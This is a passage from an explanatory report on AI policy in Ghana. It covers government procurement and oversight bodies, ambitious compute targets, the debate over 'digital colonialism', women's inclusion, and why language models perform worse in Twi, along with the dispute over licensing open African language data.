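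Several planned measures would help officials judge the AI they buy. Public servants should carry out an ethical impact assessment when they procure AI, and agencies that use it would have to publish guidelines explaining how their systems make decisions. The government also plans to train civil servants, and one of its suggested models is a free 13-hour online course. That is enough time to teach them about false alarms, but too little to train them to audit AI systems.

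Other measures may work against good judgement. The government wants to put AI projects into the performance contracts of ministers and directors, and to reward civil servants for using AI. It also asks for risk assessments and for rewards that favour responsible uses, but an official whose appraisal depends on launching an AI system still has a strong reason to believe the vendor's claims.

The strategy plans an independent Responsible AI Authority as its main new institution, to be set up in the first year. The authority would coordinate ministries, monitor progress every quarter and promote responsible use. The government's list of six preliminary tasks for it does not include testing products or stopping purchases. The strategy also gives a separate National AI Office "oversight of AI system qualification", which is closer to those powers, but that office would sit under the ministry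 that is promoting AI.

Ghana had already proposed a Responsible AI Office in a 2022 strategy, but a new government shelved the strategy and the office remained inactive, according to *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*, a study for the African digital rights organisation CIPESA (Anthonio and Kagyah, 2025). In September 2025 Ghana had no institutional framework for overseeing the ethics, transparency or accountability of AI. Enforcement of its 2012 data protection law was weak, partly because the Data Protection Commission had limited capacity, and many companies failed to report data breaches within 72 hours. Under the new strategy, the same commission may incubate the Responsible AI Authority, which would stretch its capacity further.

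Anthonio and Kagyah also show the limits of Gordon's warning. They describe alarm over surveillance under Ghana's "Safe City" programme and over the state's purchase of phone-cracking tools and spyware. The danger in these cases is that the technology will work as the seller promised. Officials who are good at judging products could make such surveillance more effective, so citizens also need courts, journalists and an independent regulator able to question the purchase itself.

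Isaac Wiafe, a professor at the University of Ghana, gave an inaugural lecture called "Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana" on 2 July 2026 (date inferred from Ghanaian Times' *Prof. Isaac Wiafe calls for human-centred AI to drive Ghana’s development*, 2026). According to University of Ghana's *AI Must Serve Ghana’s Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence*, he said that AI can predict floods, but the prediction helps only if institutions respond and people change their behaviour. In his research, many drivers, hairdressers, food vendors and other informal workers had heard of AI, but very few understood how it could improve their businesses. Wiafe still wanted Ghana to create AI as well as consume it, through investment in data, talent, shared computing infrastructure and university research.

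### The cost of building at home

Building AI locally can become very expensive, as the strategy's most ambitious targets show. The government wants public and private computers in Ghana to reach a combined 10²¹ operations a second by 2027 and 10²⁵ by 2035. At the numerical precision commonly used in training, a leading AI chip performs a few times 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the first target alone implies hundreds of thousands of chips. The second is 10,000 times higher. To power these computers, the government wants energy capacity to grow to about three to ten times its size every year. No national grid could plausibly grow that fast until 2035. Officials who could judge technical claims well would probably have removed these targets.

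The plan for GhanaChat, a language model trained on government data, is more realistic, but every agency would have to use it. The government reasons that staff who use foreign AI systems send confidential information abroad. That is a fair concern, but running an existing open model on the government's own computers could address it for much less than building a new one. Making GhanaChat compulsory would also leave agencies unable to refuse it if it worked badly, which is a risk because Ghanaian developers can oversell their work too.

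Cost is therefore a strong objection to training large models in every country, a weaker one to adapting open models, and only a slight one to hiring a few dozen people to test products and negotiate contracts.

### Pooling expertise across Africa

Even testers may be too scarce for each of 54 countries to have its own team, and a regional body could do some of the work once for everyone. The African Union has made a start. A speaker at its session in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Day 2 Workshop Room 5 Open Forum 43* (2025) described an online platform that lists about 2,400 innovations from across the continent, with contacts for the people behind them. Such a catalogue is useful to buyers, but they can't learn from it which products work. The speaker also said the African Union was helping countries write national data governance frameworks.

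A shared laboratory could measure the X-ray tool's sensitivity and specificity on African patients and publish the results. It couldn't tell each ministry what share of alarms would be right, because that depends on how common the disease is in the country and on the equipment in its clinics. National officials would still have to finish the calculation, but they would need less expertise than if they had to do all of it.

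Sharing test data across borders also requires compatible rules. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* records a 2025 debate over how far African countries should harmonise their data rules or keep their own. This objection changes the argument's conclusion somewhat. The capacity has to exist in Africa, but much of it needn't exist in every country.

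### The dispute over "digital colonialism"

Many African writers and politicians describe the problem in stronger terms than Gordon did. Birhane (2020) wrote of "algorithmic colonialism", in which technology monopolies present exploitation as help for the unbanked and the unconnected. In *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, Salami (2024) compares foreign control of the continent's technology with nineteenth-century colonial rule. Ghana's communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, warned of "data colonisation" at a summit in Accra in December 2025 and said Africans might soon be discussing reparations for it, according to MyJoyOnline (2025).

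The comparison has some merit. A few foreign companies own most of the infrastructure, and African governments have little bargaining power with them. When a donor ties its money to its own country's products, as Gordon described in 2008, the recipient is not entirely free to choose.

Colonial powers ruled by force, but ministries can often decline the contracts behind what is called "digital colonialism". The phrase can also excuse the officials who signed them. Researchers have contested it, and *Digital Sovereignty*, a collection of essays on Africa from the South African Research Chair in Industrial Development, has a chapter whose title begins "Contesting Digital Colonialism Narratives".

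Gordon is not known to have used the phrase. In 2008 she criticised both aggressive sellers and inexperienced governments, but in the surviving sentence from Montréal she blamed the decision-makers. The diagnosis affects policy, because a government that mainly blames foreign domination will tend to prefer domestic suppliers, as Ghana does with GhanaChat, while one that mainly blames its own inexperience will hire people to test what it buys from any supplier.

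## Women and African languages in AI

A ministry that tests an AI system only in English may buy one that many citizens cannot use. In Ghana, such a system would exclude more women than men. The country's statistical service counted 4.6 million illiterate women and 3.3 million illiterate men in 2021, according to *Women and AI* (2026), an account by the Ghanaian technology site Tech Labari of a talk by the legal officer Vanessa Kofinti.

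### Three meanings of inclusion

Inclusion in AI can mean that people are able to use a system, that its training data represents them, or that they have a say in its design. A system can be inclusive in one of these ways but not the others.

Suppose Ghana's health insurance scheme launched a chatbot to answer questions about renewing membership, and it worked well in English but not in Twi, a form of Akan, the country's most widely spoken language. A market trader who speaks only Twi could not use it by herself. Her son could give her some access by typing her questions in English, but the chatbot's model would still have learned very little from people who speak as she does. The developer could correct that by adding thousands of hours of Twi recordings, but she would still have no say in whether the service should run on a website, when an ordinary phone call might suit her better.

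Even AI systems built by local designers can lack local data. Students and recent graduates of the University of Ghana are building an assistant called Nana Aba AI, which answers spoken questions about admissions, courses and campus life. The vice-chancellor, Nana Aba Appiah Amfo, described a demonstration in the University of Ghana's *VC Prof. Nana Aba Appiah Amfo Showcases UG's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The assistant reproduced her voice very accurately in English but had trouble with Ghanaian names and places, which she attributed to the data.

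In *Women in Tech* (2019), a book of profiles from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), Gordon said she wanted women to shape technology as well as use it. She also warned that it is always dangerous to let other people tell your story.

### Gordon's work on women in technology

Gordon probably describes herself as a Pan-Africanist and a feminist, because re:publica's 2018 speaker biography and a later one from WSA, which runs the World Summit Awards, use almost the same wording. At the Accra centre she encouraged more women to go into science and technology, according to World Science Forum. Creative Commons calls her contribution there significant but gives no figures. She also mentors start-ups and NGOs for women in technology and sits on some of their boards, according to Chatham House.

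Gordon is an Associate Fellow at the Gender and Growth Initiative, which tries to keep women's economic empowerment on the G20's agenda, according to Chatham House's *International Policy Forum* (2018). Its July 2019 forum included a panel on building human values into AI, where Allison Gardner, a co-founder of Women Leading in AI, spoke, according to Keele University. There is no evidence that Gordon took part.

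Gordon's interest in what the internet could do for women goes back at least to 2001, when she was working for UNDP in India and an earthquake destroyed hundreds of thousands of homes in Gujarat. She told BMZ that village women had taught one another to build earthquake-resistant houses by exchanging video and audio files over very slow connections. This let them produce and share technical knowledge without relying on text.

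In *Stability and Innovation*, a chapter on Ghana that she wrote in March 2024, Gordon (2025) reported that more men than women own and manage phones, and that families steer clever girls towards medicine, law and teaching. She thought that changing this would take a lot of outreach to parents. But she also reported that women run much of Ghana's informal business and have taken up mobile money enthusiastically, and that even traders who cannot read use it and advertise on social media. This suggests that illiteracy need not keep people away from technology if designers allow for users who cannot read.

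No statement by Gordon that directly links gender to AI has been found. WSA lists both gender and the ethics and security of AI among her current interests, but as separate subjects.

UN Women's *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality* (2024) traces part of the gender bias in AI to the smaller number of women online, which leaves developers with less data about them. Kofinti gave the example of a credit-scoring system that learns from urban transactions and then underrates rural women traders. She also said that only 17 per cent of African countries publish figures on internet use by gender, so officials would struggle to see such a problem. These mechanisms are plausible, though Tech Labari cites no measured case of harm in Ghana. Gordon's point about phones also suggests that if a trader takes payments on her husband's phone, her sales may build up his credit record instead of hers.

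### Gordon on language and literacy

Gordon's most recent known remarks on AI, in her 2024 chapter, include several about language. She wrote that Ghana had not made enough progress in using AI to translate key government documents into its main languages, and that only very basic tools existed for this. Computational linguistics, the field behind such tools, was "not yet established" in the country's universities. She recommended public money for content in local languages, for translation and for online services.

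In the same chapter, Gordon cited an official estimate that more than eight million Ghanaians over the age of six were functionally illiterate, most of them women, and noted that online government services often lacked audio in local languages. This implies that voice services in those languages would help women most, though she did not draw that conclusion.

Gordon was concerned with spoken and written African languages before the current AI boom. She has advised kasahorow, an organisation that helps speakers of African languages use them online. By 2018 she was also chairing Literacy Bridge Ghana, which gives poor families practical knowledge on demand and is best known for the Talking Book, an audio device for people who cannot read. In 2019 she told BMZ that schools needed digital teaching materials in local languages. She added that most Ghanaian schools taught programming on paper and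 many had no electricity.

Multilingualism online is also an IFAP priority, but no remarks by Gordon on AI and African languages have surfaced from her years as chair.

Her criticism of the universities now looks a little dated. The University of Ghana has developed a keyboard for eleven Ghanaian languages and spell-checkers for Akan and Ewe. Its researchers have collected thousands of hours of transcribed speech in languages including Akan, Ewe and Dagbani. Their Ɔbaa Panin chatbot comes close to what Gordon wanted from public services. It answers questions about pregnancy and childbirth aloud in Akan, using Ghana's official guidelines for safe motherhood. The university has not said how often the chatbot's answers are right.

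### Why language models do worse in Twi

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech from which AI systems can learn. A language can have millions of speakers and still be low-resource, as Twi is, because Ghana's schools and government mostly use English. Much knowledge also passes from person to person by word of mouth. Deshni Govender, of the German-funded programme FAIR Forward, pointed out that tone, cadence and the identity of the storyteller then carry part of the meaning, according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025). (NLP, natural language processing, is software that handles human language.)

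The shortage of data affects a model even before training, when the developer splits all the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The most frequent fragments get their own tokens, so a common English word usually becomes one token, while a Twi word of the same length may become four or five. A Twi sentence then takes more computation to process, and the model has to learn its meaning from pieces that mean little by themselves.

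During training, the model predicts the next token again and again, and the training software adjusts its weights to reduce the average error:

average error = (English share × English error) + (Twi share × Twi error) + the same for every other language

Suppose English makes up half of the training text and Twi one ten-thousandth. Reducing the Twi error from 4 to 2 would lower the average error by 0.0002, the same as reducing the English error by only 0.0004. Training on this mixture therefore mostly improves the model's English.

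Developers can give Twi a larger share of the training data than it naturally has, but if they have little Twi text, they soon repeat the same sentences. The model may then memorise them without getting much better at new ones. The subject of the text also matters, because a model whose Twi text comes mainly from Bible translations will learn few Twi words for insurance.

Models transfer a good deal of what they learn in one language to others. A model that can explain in English how to renew an insurance card can often do so in a language with much less training data. Transfer helps less with proverbs, with local names and with tone, which ordinary Twi spelling does not mark.

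A voice service has to recognise the caller's speech, find the answer and speak it. If these steps succeed 85, 90 and 95 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, only about 73 per cent of callers will hear a correct and clear answer.

The gap varies with the model, the language and the task, so a public body should measure it before buying a system. An overall score can hide the worst results. In an invented trial, 1,000 people use the insurance chatbot, 800 in English and 200 in Twi, and half of each group are women. The chatbot gives correct answers to 94 per cent of the English speakers, 80 per cent of the men speaking Twi and 60 per cent of the women speaking Twi, perhaps because most of the Twi recordings came from men. Its overall score is still 89 per cent, and the overall gap between men and women is only four points. Kofinti wants regular audits of AI systems for both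 gender and language bias. Auditors would have to check the two together to find how poorly this chatbot serves women speaking Twi.

### What UNESCO asks of governments

The UNESCO Recommendation is much more demanding on gender than on language. It asks states to set aside public money for programmes that support women, include a gender action plan in national digital policy, and consider gender in every ethical impact assessment. States should also keep stereotypes out of AI systems and promote balanced numbers of women and men in research teams, on company boards and in top management. These measures cover all three meanings of inclusion. UNESCO also favours datasets that record gender, which auditors would need for a trial like the one above.

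The Recommendation mostly "encourages" states to act on language, for example by using AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages and by studying how translation software and voice assistants affect the way people speak. UNESCO warns that such tools could reduce the use of some languages and dialects until they disappear. Ghanaians, for instance, might speak English to their phones instead of Twi if the phones recognised English better. The Recommendation is firmer on education, saying that online courses in AI ethics should be available in local languages.

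### Who gains from open language data

The obvious remedy for a shortage of Twi data is to collect more and let everyone use it. Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice project have recorded more than 30,000 hours of speech in over 180 languages, and Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that owners use to give up their rights. Anyone, including a large company, may then use the data without paying or giving credit.

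Paul Azunre founded GhanaNLP, a group that builds language software for Ghana. In the undated *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre*, he said the group had provided the first equivalent of Google Translate for Ghanaian languages, and that more than 100,000 people had used its app. Some were medical workers posted to areas whose languages they did not speak. GhanaNLP also published open Twi datasets, which Azunre said Meta used for No Language Left Behind, its translation model for about 200 languages. Meta published the model too, but under a licence that rules out commercial use, so a Ghanaian start-up could not simply build a business on it.

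Azunre called the presence of large technology companies "a double-edged sword". Google had given GhanaNLP more than $50,000, which helped its research. But he said Meta had marketed "really poor" models for Ghanaian languages as high quality, drowning out groups that worked with local communities. As a competitor, he is not a neutral judge of Meta's models. If they were as poor as he says, the open data had not given Meta much of an advantage. Most of the harm he describes came from publicity, which a stricter data licence would not have changed. Ghanaian media covered Meta for free but asked his group for up to $10,000 for a campaign.

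At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, Melissa Omino, who directs a Kenyan research centre on intellectual property, said that making language data free for everyone gives local companies less reason to invest in it, because larger competitors will beat them in the market. She argued that both the people who speak a language and the developers who turn it into a dataset should have a say in its use. The communities she had consulted mostly wanted a lasting benefit that everyone could share, such as access to the finished tools, and thought royalties fell short of that.

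Omino presented NOODL, a new dual licence that offers different terms to different users, as a way to start such negotiations. For example, a start-up in Kumasi might use a set of recordings for free, while a multinational would have to negotiate a payment or another benefit. Creative Commons had just published a milder proposal for "preference signals", which let the people in charge of a dataset state how they would like AI developers to use it. Govender suggested an international agreement modelled on the Nagoya Protocol, under which those who use a country's plants or animals for research share the benefits.

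All of these proposals have to settle who may negotiate for a language. A village can perhaps agree on terms for recordings of its own stories, but no organisation can speak for millions of Twi speakers. Copyright protects particular texts and recordings, not a language itself, and it is hard to prove that a company trained a model on a particular dataset. A company that dislikes the terms may leave the language out, and people who speak it would then get a worse service. At the same session, Elikplim Sabblah, an adviser on AI policy in Ghana, argued that the data and models should be open to all because proverbs and stories belong to the whole community. He also said that some people were tired of contributing to data collection. More may refuse if they never see a benefit.

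Gordon has sympathies on both sides. She has long promoted open licences, but in her 2024 chapter she complained that the big platforms "hold and mine users' data for free" and pay no tax on their local earnings. She is not known to have said which licence language data should have.

Dual licences make most sense for large collections that a company could not easily replace, such as thousands of hours of transcribed speech. They are probably not worth the trouble for a few thousand sentences of text. The government documents that Gordon wants translated should be open to everyone, since the public has paid for them and the aim is to reach as many people as possible. Each translation would also give developers matching sentences in English and Twi, which are among the most useful materials for training translation software.
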